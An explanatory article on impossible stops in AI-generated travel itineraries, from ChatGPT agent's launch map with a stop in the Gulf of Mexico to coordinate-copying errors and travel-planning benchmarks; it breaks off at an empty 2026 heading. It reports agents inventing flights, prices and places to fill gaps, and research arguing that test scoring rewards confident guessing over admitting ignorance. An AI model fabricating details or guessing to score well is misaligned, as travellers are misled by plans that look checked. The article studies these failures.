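# Impossible stops in AI-generated travel itineraries: how they arise and how they are detected

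## The baseball-stadium tour with a stop in the Gulf of Mexico

An impossible stop is a point in a travel plan that a traveller cannot visit as planned. The place may not exist, may be somewhere other than where the plan puts it, may be closed that day, or may be too far from the previous stop to reach in time. Human planners make these mistakes too, but such mistakes have drawn new attention since companies began offering travel planning as a use for language models, which are programs trained to continue text. A language model can produce a false hotel name, street address or departure time that reads as smoothly as a true one.

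On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code. In the launch video, the agent planned a tour of baseball stadiums and drew a map with one stop in the Gulf of Mexico.

### The launch of 17 July 2025

In OpenAI's 25-and-a-half-minute video *Introduction to ChatGPT agent* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman and four colleagues (Casey Chu, Isa Fulford, Yash Kumar and Zhiqing Sun) introduce the product and try it out. The main task was planning a trip to a friend's wedding. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*, the agent worked on it for about 18 minutes, pausing once to ask the user a question, and found a $1,500 tuxedo and a five-night hotel stay on Maui for $4,600. According to TechRadar's live blog *OpenAI just announced ChatGPT Agent*, the presenters used a phone to ask for stickers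 of the team mascot while the wedding task ran, and later had the agent turn evaluation figures from Google Drive into slides.

*OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*, an article by Frank Landymore for the technology site Futurism, describes a request to plan a trip to every Major League Baseball stadium in the United States, about 29 stops. The agent produced a map with one stop in the Gulf of Mexico. Landymore adds that the game times "appear to be wrong", but he doesn't say which games, how large the errors were or what schedule he compared them with. Kumar, the product lead, remarked, "Cool looking map, I guess." Landymore writes that the presenters generally passed over such mistakes and seemed reluctant to check the agent's work at all.

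There is little reason to doubt that the map showed a stop at sea. Landymore links to a Reddit screenshot of it, and OpenAI still lists the replay among its livestreams. Other coverage adds almost nothing. TechRadar's live blog has no entry about baseball, and Coconote's *ChatGPT Agent Launch Summary* (2025), a machine-generated digest of the video, has only the words "itinerary creation" in a list of demonstrations, which could equally refer to the wedding trip.

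Landymore places the stop on the map and does not mention a written itinerary, and no transcript of the video seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the agent's text had the same error. If the text gave the right ballpark, city and date, and only the marker was misplaced, a traveller following the text would still have got to a game. If the text also included the sea stop, or if the agent calculated driving times from the misplaced marker, the plan itself was broken. Nobody seems to have reported the marker's label either, so it is unclear which ballpark, if any, it represented.

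OpenAI appears never to have explained the error, so any account of how the marker ended up in the water, whether through a garbled coordinate or an invented address, is conjecture. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which OpenAI posted the same day, does not mention the map. It lists planning and booking travel itineraries as a use of the product and acknowledges, in general terms, that the agent "can still make mistakes".

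No one appears to have given the same request to a 2026 agent and published the result. The test would be worth running because it would be easy and the product has changed considerably. OpenAI now labels the 2025 post outdated and has since added features relevant to both of Landymore's complaints. TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new live events search to find a show* covers a search for upcoming performances and sporting events, with links to ticket sellers. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got New Mapping Features* concludes that the mapping features do not work very well yet. Neither review repeats the stadium tour, so neither shows whether a current agent would get it right.

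The episode is limited evidence about agents in general. It shows that OpenAI presented a generated plan at a product launch with no visible check of its stops. Presenters with 25 minutes of airtime have good reasons not to look up 29 ballparks, and the lack of a check on camera is weak evidence about how OpenAI tests its products otherwise.

An error rate cannot be estimated from this one episode. With one failure in one observed attempt, the standard exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval assumes a random sample, whereas OpenAI chose the task, and a Reddit user and a journalist then singled out the error. The wedding plans drew no such complaint, but nobody reported checking them either. The test results in OpenAI's launch post do not provide a rate, since none of the tests is built around travel planning. The closest is probably BrowseComp, on which the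 agent scored 68.9%, but it measures how well an agent locates hard-to-find information on the web, and a ballpark's address is easy to find.

### What an agent does

People in the field use the word "agent" for several different things. In *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, on his weblog, Simon Willison settles on language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools might include a browser, a code terminal or a map service. He compared definitions in a launch-day discussion on Hacker News, a copy of which is on frontpage. Anthropic's definition, as he summarizes it, is close to his own. OpenAI's is vaguer, covering AI systems that can do work for the user independently, and describes what a customer hopes for. The loop definition is more useful for tracing errors because it identifies the steps where a false detail could get in.

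A surrounding program gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, and the model continues the text. If the continuation contains a tool call, meaning a request to outside software, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from this longer text, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. For a stadium tour, the calls might include a search for each club's schedule, some code to put the stops in order, and more code to draw a map. There is no record of which of these steps ChatGPT agent took in the video.

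Nothing in the loop forces the model to look anything up. A commenter in the same discussion said that the model sometimes bases a research report on a search and sometimes makes up the whole thing without a single tool call. So even if an agent has a browser, a given address or game time may not have come from a web page.

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier OpenAI products, Operator and deep research. Operator could scroll, click and type on websites, but it could not do deep analysis or write detailed reports. Deep research analysed and summarised large amounts of information but could not use a site's controls or reach pages behind a login. OpenAI gave the combined agent a visual browser, which works with pages through their buttons and menus, and a text browser for simpler queries. It also added a terminal for running code and direct access to APIs, the interfaces through which one program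 requests data from another. These tools share one virtual computer, so the agent can download a file through a browser, process it in the terminal and open the output in the visual browser. Users can also link their accounts, such as Gmail. TechRadar reported that OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model which tool to pick for each request.

OpenAI also trained the agent to ask permission before consequential actions such as purchases, but drawing a map is not one of them.

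### Stops, times, journeys and constraints

An itinerary consists of stops, each with a place and a time, and the journeys between them. A list of 29 ballparks lacks the times and journeys, which are the parts that are hard to get right.

A constraint is a condition that the plan must meet. Some constraints come from the user, such as a budget or a refusal to drive at night, and others come from facts about the world, such as opening hours and distances. Users rarely state the second kind. For example, people who ask for a stadium tour don't specify that the stadiums should be on land.

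TechRadar's test of the live events search shows how a stated constraint can slip. The reviewer wanted two tickets for a show in Manhattan in February 2027, at no more than $100 each. For the first weekend of the month the search turned up Jerry Seinfeld at the Beacon Theatre. The show was real and so was the date, but the cheapest tickets on Ticketmaster for the Friday performance cost $115. The reviewer found this out by leaving ChatGPT and looking. (A wider search then produced a comedian at Town Hall with tickets from $50 to $95 before tax, so the budget was not unreasonable.)

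Constraints on time link each stop to the next. For any two stops in a row, the plan has to satisfy

departure from the first stop + travel time ≤ arrival at the second stop

and each visit also has to fall within the hours when the place is open or the game is on. Suppose a game starts at 13:00 and lasts three hours. The traveller leaves at 16:00. If the next ballpark is four hours away by road, the earliest arrival is 20:00, and a plan that has the traveller in a seat there for a 19:00 start fails by an hour. Both games may be real and both start times correct. The error sits between the two lines of the plan, and a reader who checks each line separately will miss it.

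Baseball makes the problem harder than most sightseeing does, because each club plays half its games away. A ballpark is a sensible stop only when its club is at home, and moving one stop by a day can spoil the next several. Twenty-nine ballparks can be visited in about 9 × 10³⁰ different orders, and the schedule rules out many of them in any given summer. Fans have been working on this for years. Landymore points out that a Google search turns up dozens of websites with advice on this exact trip, including a tool for planning it.

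### The dispute over "hallucination"

A hallucination, as the term is used here, is output stated as fact that neither the sources at hand nor the world supports. Commentators often apply the word to any false detail from a language model, but the narrower definition is more useful here. Simon Willison records a clear case from May 2025 in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*. He gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, a document with one entirely white page and one entirely black page, and asked for a description. The model described a stylized red maple leaf and the silhouette of a sitting cat. The full-size GPT-4.1 described both pages correctly.

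Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking claims online, thinks careless use has made the word "hallucination" "nearly worthless". In a passage that Willison quoted in September 2025, he recalls that it first referred to the odd, specific problem of models making things up out of nothing. People then stretched it to cover any error or imperfect summary. His example was a Google search tool that sometimes repeated a common falsehood about a photograph. The tool had correctly summarised web pages that were wrong, which for Caulfield is a different fault.

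Willison had met the same objection in December 2024. Google's AI summary had given a plot, two directors and a release date for *Encanto 2*, a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film. The details came from a wiki where fans post ideas for sequels. When Willison called this a hallucination, some readers replied that the model had summarised the pages it received, as it was meant to. He conceded that this was not a classic hallucination, but maintained that Google's system as a whole was making untrue statements about the world.

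Caulfield's view is more useful to anyone who wants to repair a system. A model that invents a stadium may improve if it is given a good page, while a model that repeats a bad page needs a better one or a way to detect that the page is unreliable. The distinction matters very little to the traveller, because the stadium doesn't exist in either case.

Some cases fall in between. Another commenter in the launch-day discussion had given the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot a screenshot of a cinema's showings and asked which one best fitted his schedule. The answer allowed for 20 minutes of trailers, but the chatbot had misread the times in the screenshot, and repeated attempts to correct it failed. The definition above counts the false times as hallucinations because the screenshot did not support them, but Caulfield might well call them misreadings.

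The Gulf stop was a hallucination if the model made up the position, but not if it copied the position from a faulty web page. "Impossible stop" is the safer term because it describes the plan without assuming a cause.

### Four kinds of impossible stop

A reader can check what is wrong with an impossible stop, but usually nobody outside the company can check how it arose, so it helps to sort these stops by type of error.

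1. *No such place.* The plan names a ballpark, hotel or ferry terminal that does not exist. This is the travel version of *Encanto 2*.
2. *Wrong location.* The place exists, but the plan or its map puts it somewhere else, perhaps in another city of the same name or out at sea.
3. *Wrong for the date.* The place exists and the plan has it in the right spot, but the visit cannot happen then. The museum shuts on Mondays, or the home club is playing away that week.
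4. *Unreachable in time.* Each stop is fine on its own, but the journey from one to the next takes longer than the plan allows.

The Gulf stop appears to be a wrong location, assuming the marker stood for a real ballpark. If the label named an invented one, the stop belongs under "no such place". The faulty game times are harder to classify without knowing how far off they were. A stop is wrong for the date if the plan sends the traveller on the wrong day or after the game has ended. But if the error only makes the traveller half an hour late, they miss an inning or two, and calling the stop impossible would be an exaggeration.

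A misplaced map marker can also make an unreachable stop look easy to reach, because software that measures distances from the marker will miscalculate the journeys to and from it.

Stops that are unreachable in time are probably the easiest to overlook, because every name and address in the plan is correct. The blogger OGWiseman, in *A.I. ruined my road trip*, used AI to plan a drive through Mexico in 2026. It did well at finding hotels and restaurants, but every version of the plan underestimated driving times. This is one traveller's experience with unnamed software, though an error that recurs in the same direction in every draft looks more like a bias than chance. OGWiseman also notes that the AI failed to anticipate the violence in the state of Jalisco after the death of the cartel leader known as El Mencho. None of the four kinds of impossible stop covers that problem, because a town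 can exist, be where the map shows it, be open and be within easy reach, yet still be unsafe to visit that week.

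## How a false stop enters an itinerary

To put the Houston ballpark on the map of a stadium tour, an agent has to produce its name, attach an address and a game time, obtain a latitude and longitude, carry those coordinates through any later steps, and draw the marker. A fault at any stage can make the stop wrong, because the later stages mostly use whatever they receive. Only some of the faults below could have put a marker in the Gulf of Mexico during OpenAI's launch demonstration, and nobody has confirmed any of them as the cause.

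### Choosing a name

At the first stage, the model receives the user's request and any text the agent has gathered, then generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the surrounding program picks one, and the process repeats. Unless the agent searches for a ballpark's name, nothing compares it with a list of real ballparks. The model has learned from text in which "Memorial", "Park", "Field" and city names appear in many combinations, so it can assign a fairly high probability to the name of a ballpark that was never built.

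The clearest published examples concern dissertations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral thesis. The correct title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university and the wrong year. Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007. Both titles combine phrases that are common in the field into a title the thesis never had, and a chatbot can produce a nonexistent hotel in the same way.

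Kalai and colleagues explain such errors in two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Imagine a sorting program that has to separate valid statements from plausible errors, on an even mix of the two. One could build the sorter out of the language model itself, by accepting a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. If the sorter often goes wrong, the model's probabilities do not separate truth from falsehood, and a model that generates text from those probabilities will generate some falsehoods. The proof gives the bound

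model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorter's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and standard pretraining tends to keep δ small too.

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other birthdays. For facts like this, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Street addresses are probably similar. A major-league ballpark's name and city appear in many documents, so a model is less likely to get them wrong than the address of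 a guesthouse with a single listing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't remove the problem because most tests of language models reward guessing. A right answer gets one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets nothing, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average while abstaining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same answer averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points and abstaining is the better choice. Web search does not remove the incentive, since under the usual scoring a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing.

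*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, which adds pressure in the same direction.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disagrees most sharply, arguing that scoring affects only the style of the output because a language model must produce some continuation and cannot withhold one. That premise is right, but "I don't know" is also a continuation. Experiments also count against the claim that scoring affects only style. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), training with a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely damaging performance, particularly in larger models. The reported experiments include a set of mathematics problems, so it is unclear how well the method carries over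 to hotels and ballparks.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents another rival explanation alongside the scoring argument. It relies on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain. The two claims mostly address different things, because the proof concerns answering every input correctly and OpenAI's claim concerns avoiding confident falsehoods. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" fails to answer many questions, but it never states a falsehood with confidence.

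A more serious gap is that the work includes no experiment. Its co-author Vempala called it "entirely theoretical" in a talk that shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, restates the argument. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two empirically. This distinction matters for a travel planner because a lookup can supply missing knowledge, but only different training or scoring will make a model report that the lookup failed.

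### Attaching facts to the name

Once the text contains a place's name, the model or a search fills in the address, opening hours and date of the visit. This step can add false details to a real place, even when the agent has the right page open.

Richard Hershberger, who has written on early baseball, described a small test of this in the comments on Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025). He asked several chatbots for Bobby Mathews's 1886 earned run average (a pitching statistic), which anyone can look up in a table. ChatGPT wrongly answered that Mathews did not play that year. Claude gave no figure but pointed to the page that had it. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave the correct figure of 3.96, but when asked about 1878, it also gave a figure, although Mathews was not on a major-league team that year. These are one person's trials from August 2025, and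 newer models may well do better. A baseball schedule is also a table, and asking for a home game on a day without one resembles the 1878 question because the requested entry does not exist.

In an OpenAI chart covering ordinary ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on, 4.5% of claims from GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. If a 29-stop tour listed one game date per stop and the 4.5% rate applied, it would contain 1.3 wrong dates on average. The chart covers all kinds of questions, so the rate for game dates could be much higher or lower.

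### Obtaining coordinates

To place the stop on a map, the agent needs its latitude and longitude. It can get them by sending the name or address to a geocoding service, or the model can generate them from what it learned in training.

Language models learn roughly where places are. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed place names such as Fenway Park to Meta's open Llama-2 models and recorded the activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict each place's coordinates from the activations. For the largest Llama-2 model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in position among places around the world and 86% within the United States, but only 36% within New York City. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole state or country out of the fitting, the probe placed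 that region in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Even when a probe can extract a location from the activations, the model may not write the correct coordinates when a user asks for them.

In the later *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) asked 14 models directly which city was at a given pair of coordinates, without letting them use tools. The models named the right country in 59–97% of cases and the right city in only 1–23%. Accuracy was higher for North American cities (14.7%) than for South Asian ones (2.6%). The scoring is somewhat harsh, because the answer key has a single point for each city and a neighbouring town counts as wrong. In a second test, the models received a city's name and one of its coordinates and had to supply the other to within 0.1 degrees, or at most about 11 km. They succeeded 8.3% of the time on average. Part of the difficulty may have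 been telling apart places with the same name, since the sample question was about a San Diego at latitude 10.33, which can't be the one in California. Truong and colleagues found elsewhere that models tend to choose the famous place when several share a name, for example taking Rye to be the English town when the question was about the one in Australia, a mistake that would put an itinerary's stop on the wrong continent.

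The errors are much smaller for well-known landmarks. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) reports typical errors of 268 metres for GPT-4o and 317 metres for Gemini 2.0 Flash when the models had to give one landmark's coordinates to six decimal places, a precision of about 11 centimetres. Gemini's answers were within a few tens of metres of one another, but the cluster was about 316 metres too far north. A repeated answer from the same model is therefore poor confirmation that the location is correct.

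The newest models still recall street-level positions badly. In *LimoBench*, Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 plainly worded questions about places, routes and distances in West Lafayette, Indiana, and counted a coordinate as correct if it was within 50 metres of the answer. Without tools, models from several companies scored between 0.5% and 12.0%, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 3.1%, and more reasoning raised that only to 4.3%. With a set of map tools, it scored 99.3%. The tools and the answer key came from the same copy of OpenStreetMap, so the 99.3% measures how well the model retrieved what the map contained, and an answer that repeated an error in the map would have counted as correct. The same model scored 50.8% and 75.8% with two other toolsets, mostly because they lacked a tool for some of the questions.

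A model with tools can also choose the wrong place. On 12 further questions with looser wording, GPT-6 Luna twice based its answer on the wrong Starbucks, although the tools had not failed.

The tests suggest that an ordinary recall error would not put Houston's ballpark in the sea. Choudhary and colleagues found errors of hundreds of metres to several kilometres in a preliminary trial in four cities, and the ballpark is roughly 70 km from the open Gulf. Tropicana Field in St. Petersburg, Florida, is only about 11 km from the open Gulf, so a large but plausible error could put it in the water. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) reports much larger errors. GPT-5.1 located 365 place names as if they were missing from official lists, and two of its answers were more than 161 km off. A statistical method was also more than 161 km off on the same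 two names. In both cases the coordinates in the specimen records were far from the official location, so the input data may have caused the errors.

### Copying the numbers from step to step

Suppose the geocoder returns the correct coordinates for Houston, about 29.76, −95.36. The result becomes part of the agent's text. The model may then have to copy both numbers when it requests a route or writes the code for a map, and it could change a digit each time.

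If 29.76 becomes 25.76, the latitude drops by 4 degrees. Taking the Earth as a sphere with a radius of 6,371 km, the marker moves

4 × (π/180) × 6,371 km ≈ 445 km

due south, into the Gulf of Mexico. The 5 isn't special. Any digit from 0 to 8 in place of the 9 puts the marker somewhere in the Gulf. A wrong digit in the second decimal place, on the other hand, moves it less than 7 km, which nobody would notice on a map of the whole country.

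Other slips send the Houston marker elsewhere:

| Fault | Coordinates used | Where the marker falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.76, −95.36 | Central Houston |
| One wrong digit | 25.76, −95.36 | Gulf of Mexico |
| Lost minus sign | 29.76, 95.36 | South-eastern Tibet |
| Latitude and longitude swapped | −95.36, 29.76 | Nowhere, since latitude ends at −90 |
| Missing values replaced by zeros | 0, 0 | Atlantic Ocean off West Africa |

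Latitude and longitude are easily swapped because some mapping formats put latitude first and others put longitude first. The swapped coordinates of a New York ballpark are a valid location in Antarctica, so software that only checks the permitted range will accept them. One of the loosely worded questions from Choudhary and colleagues mentions a friend in West Lafayette whose phone shows "86.91365, 40.43011". These coordinates are swapped and the longitude is missing its minus sign, so read literally they give a point in the Arctic Ocean. GPT-6 Luna with map tools got the question right in every run, but the question named the town, and an agent's code for drawing a map might not include that name.

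The zeros in the last row are one example of a default point. When a geocoder can't match an address, it may return the centre of the town, the state or even the country, and poorly written code may fill an empty field with zeros. Either way, the next step receives a valid pair of numbers and no warning. In Choudhary and colleagues' toolset, the search and routing tools do not look up names silently, so a failed lookup stays visible. The model also passes on a short identifier for each place instead of its full geometry, so it has less to miscopy.

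Of the faults in the table, only the wrong digit puts a Houston marker in the Gulf of Mexico. That fault is consistent with the launch map, but it is unclear how often models miscopy coordinates. With map tools, GPT-6 Luna answered all ten geocoding questions correctly in each of three runs, and every answer required it to write out a coordinate. Even with thirty correct answers, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in ten, and the July 2025 agent ran on an older model.

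### Drawing the map

An agent can make a map by writing code that takes a list of coordinates and draws a marker on a base map for each, or by having an image model generate the whole picture, including coastlines and labels, from a description in words. A marker at sea on a plotted map normally means that its coordinates are wrong, but an image model may have placed the marker without using any coordinates.

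A map can also mislead when every coordinate is right. Code that joins the stops in order with straight lines will draw the leg from Houston to Tampa mostly over water, including an unbroken stretch of about 600 km between the Mississippi delta and the Florida coast. A distance label or arrowhead at the midpoint, in the water just off the delta, could look like a stop at a glance. But press coverage of the launch described a stop, which doesn't fit a bare line well.

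Maps generated as images have a worse record. In August 2025, The Register, a technology news site, asked GPT-5 for a map of the United States with each state named. According to Language Log, the states had the correct shapes and sizes, but only Montana and Kansas had the right names. Oregon had become "Onegon" and Oklahoma "Gelahbrin". Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the post, tried the same request and got a somewhat better map, with Florida as "FEORDA". When he asked for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas, it was perfect, so the system had the correct names available but did not reproduce them in the picture. One commenter suggested that it had produced pixels resembling map lettering without treating them as words. This seems plausible, but nobody there tested it.

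The same thing can happen to numbers. Taipei Times (2026) published a report on fake satellite images of the war in Iran. The analyst Tal Hagin identified one of them as AI-generated, partly because it contained gibberish coordinates.

In July 2026, a year after the "Onegon" map, the US State Department showed a map of Africa with similar errors at the AIDS 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. According to Madison365's *State Department says it made an unfortunate error when it mislabeled countries* (2026), the map labelled six countries, and none of the lines from the names led to the right place. Nigeria had no coast, and Mozambique was in the Horn of Africa. The department blamed a team member who had hastily changed the slides just before the talk. Reuters found a watermark indicating that the image had been made with OpenAI tools, according to its report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's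 *State Department Reportedly Presented AI-Generated Map That Mislabeled Every Labeled African Country* (2026).

In the comments on Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), a reader who consulted an atlas concluded that the coloured shapes roughly matched drainage basins. The area labelled Nigeria, for example, was close to the catchment of Lake Chad. If the reader is right, the image put country names on a fairly accurate map of drainage basins. Because the names were legible, the mistake may have been easier to overlook than on a map with "Gelahbrin" on it.

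Nobody has reported whether the agent plotted its stadium map from coordinates or generated it as an image. If it generated an image, the marker's position may not correspond to any coordinates, and a search for a wrong digit would then find nothing.

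## How often agents' travel plans break the rules

Researchers measure how often agents' travel plans break the rules using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of travel requests with data to plan from and an automatic way of scoring each plan. On the first large benchmark, in 2024, the best agent met every rule for 0.6% of requests. The best models of 2026 succeed on roughly half of requests in more detailed tests, but the median model on one of those tests still fails more than 90%.

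Benchmarks can fail a plan that has no impossible stops because it goes over budget or sends the traveller to the same restaurant twice, so their headline failure rates overstate how often a plan contains an impossible stop.

### TravelPlanner's requests and rules

For *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled 1,225 requests for trips in the United States lasting three, five or seven days. They drew the departure city, destination and dates at random, and GPT-4 wrote these up as requests in ordinary English. A three-day trip covers one city. For longer trips, the request names a state, and the agent has to pick two or three cities in it.

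The agent can use only the information in a database whose records never change. Its six search tools cover 3,827,361 flights, 17,603 distance records, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions, 5,064 places to stay and a list of 312 cities. A program can therefore check the finished plan against the database.

Twenty graduate students wrote a reference plan for each request, taking about 12 minutes per plan. Xie and colleagues accepted a plan only if it passed the same checks that the agents face, so every request has at least one solution. But nobody recorded how often the students' first attempts failed, so the agents' pass rate can't be compared with a human one.

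The scored constraints come in two families. Eight "commonsense" rules apply to every plan, although the user doesn't state them:

- every detail must be in the database
- no key information may be missing, such as a night's accommodation
- each day's activities must be in that day's city
- the changes of city must be reasonable
- restaurants must not repeat
- attractions must not repeat
- the means of transport must not conflict, as they do if the traveller both drives their own car and flies
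- each stay must meet the accommodation's minimum number of nights

The five "hard" constraints, which come from the user, are the budget, house rules (such as no pets), room type, cuisine and transport. Xie and colleagues based each budget on the cost of the student's plan, which leaves little room for waste. They also describe a third family of constraints, which covers problems such as a route with no flights. They do not score it separately because an agent that ignores a missing flight usually invents one or leaves a gap.

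### The first scores

Scoring uses four rates. The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent produces any plan within 30 steps. The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints met across all plans, and the macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint in a family. A plan that meets seven of the eight commonsense constraints therefore gets credit in the micro rate but none in the macro rate. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint in both families.

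GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, had these scores on the 1,000 test requests:

| Score | Agent searches for itself | Data supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate | 93.1% | 100% |
| Commonsense rules met (micro) | 63.3% | 80.6% |
| Plans meeting all commonsense rules (macro) | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| User's constraints met (micro) | 10.5% | 44.3% |
| Plans meeting all the user's constraints (macro) | 5.5% | 23.1% |
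| Final pass rate | 0.6% | 4.4% |

The 0.6% is six plans in a thousand, and the other four models produced no passing plans when they searched for themselves. In the right-hand column, GPT-4-Turbo was given the relevant records and the destination cities and only had to assemble a plan. It still failed more than 95% of the time, so poor searching was only part of the problem. Xie and colleagues also ran a simple program that searches greedily for low cost. None of its plans passed every check, but 31.8% met all the user's constraints, more than GPT-4-Turbo achieved in either setting.

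Some failures came from rules that the model's instructions didn't state clearly. Miin and Wei (2024), in *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning*, identified the constraints GPT-4 Turbo broke most often and added a few lines about them to its instructions by hand. With the data supplied, its final pass rate on the 180 validation requests more than doubled, from 5.55% to 12.78%, but about seven in eight plans still failed.

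*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that within months another team reached a 97% pass rate on TravelPlanner by attaching a solver to the model. The scores in this section are for models without a solver.

### Which rules catch an impossible stop

Three of the eight commonsense rules directly concern whether a traveller could make the visit. The ranges below cover easy, medium and hard requests.

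| Rule | Fault it catches | Passed, agent searches | Passed, data supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Sandbox | Invented place or flight | 31–37% | 72–79% |
| Within Current City | Place in the wrong city | 67–69% | 81–89% |
| Reasonable City Route | Senseless order of cities | 45–55% | 99–100% |

Roughly two-thirds of GPT-4-Turbo's own plans broke the first rule, which covers every detail in a plan, not just the places. One example in Xie and colleagues' error analysis uses the same flight number for the outward and return journeys, although that flight runs in only one direction. The share of plans with an invented hotel or attraction must therefore be lower than the table suggests, but the published scores don't list it separately.

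The jump to 99% on the route rule is less impressive because, when the data was supplied, the destination cities came from the students' plans, so most of the route was already chosen. The improvement on the first rule is more meaningful, but over a fifth of plans still contained something that wasn't in the records the model had just received.

None of these rules covers coordinates, opening hours or the time of day, so a plan can pass with stops that are wrong for the date or unreachable in time. TravelPlanner also does not score maps, so a plan can pass even if the agent names a ballpark correctly but puts its marker in the Gulf of Mexico.

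The error analysis helps explain how the made-up details arise. For seven-day trips, the reference plans use four flight searches and four distance lookups. GPT-4-Turbo recorded an average of 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 distance lookups, then filled the gaps with made-up details or left them blank. When a search failed, the agent often repeated it. In one case, the database held flights for 2022, but the agent kept searching for flights in another year, found none and eventually gave up.

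### Clock times, real requests and tools

TravelPlanner has aged quickly as a measure of anything beyond its own database, and its successors each filled in something it lacked.

*TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) added times within the day. Its 1,000 requests cover 140 US cities, and a plan must list each visit in order, leave at least four hours between meals and allow time between landing and checking in. The data include public transport stops and 21,980 events. Human annotators took about half an hour to write each reference plan, compared with 12 minutes for TravelPlanner. With the data supplied, GPT-4o passed 3.47% of three-day trips, 1.74% of five-day trips and none of the seven-day trips. Typical faults included visits that continued after the traveller's departure and activities in the wrong order. The main results don't separate invented places from other broken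 rules.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also score plans on sliding scales, because a pass rate of zero doesn't show whether the plans nearly passed or were nonsense. A place at the nearest transit stop scores 1 for distance, a place 5 km from the stop scores 0.5, and the score falls towards zero beyond that. When they told GPT-4o how long meals and visits usually last, its meal-timing score on seven-day trips rose from 0.61 to 0.80, but its final pass rate on three-day trips halved to 1.74%.

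ChinaTravel added requests written by people, 154 for validation and 1,000 for testing, to machine-written ones. Templates did not fully capture what people wanted. For instance, a parent may say that the children can't eat spicy food, and the agent has to work out that this excludes Sichuan restaurants. The database covers ten cities, and plans must follow 25 rules about the world, including that each place exists in the city where the plan puts it.

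On the 154 validation requests, DeepSeek-V3 had the best score of any language model working alone, at 2.6%, or four plans. GPT-4o scored zero. These models are old, but a more lasting finding is that a plan can meet the user's conditions while breaking rules about the world. A model can meet any budget, for example, by listing a false price. On the easier machine-written requests, 70.6% of GPT-4o's plans in one setup met all the user's stated conditions, but none met all the rules about the world. Shao and colleagues therefore introduced a score that gives credit for meeting the user's conditions only in plans that first pass every rule about the world, and GPT-4o scored zero on that measure.

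*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced TravelBench, a more realistic benchmark based on four months of queries to Alibaba's map app, Amap. It has 500 requests that an agent can handle from a single message, 500 that need a conversation and 100 that it can't fulfil because a tool or some essential information is missing. The agent can use ten real tools, including flight, train and place search.

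Qwen-Plus scored highest on TravelBench, with 76.29 out of 100, and GPT-5.1 scored 75.04. These scores aren't pass rates, because a model judge rated each answer to the solvable requests. Invented details only lower one component of that rating, so TravelBench doesn't measure how often agents invent stops. Its clearest result is on the requests that can't be met, of which GPT-4.1 recognised 35% and Kimi-K2-0925 recognised 94%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which did best on the solvable requests, recognised only about half. Even these figures may be higher than they would be in real use, because the instructions told each agent to output a special tag if it judged the task impossible, and travellers are unlikely to remind an agent that it may decline.

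### Scores in 2026

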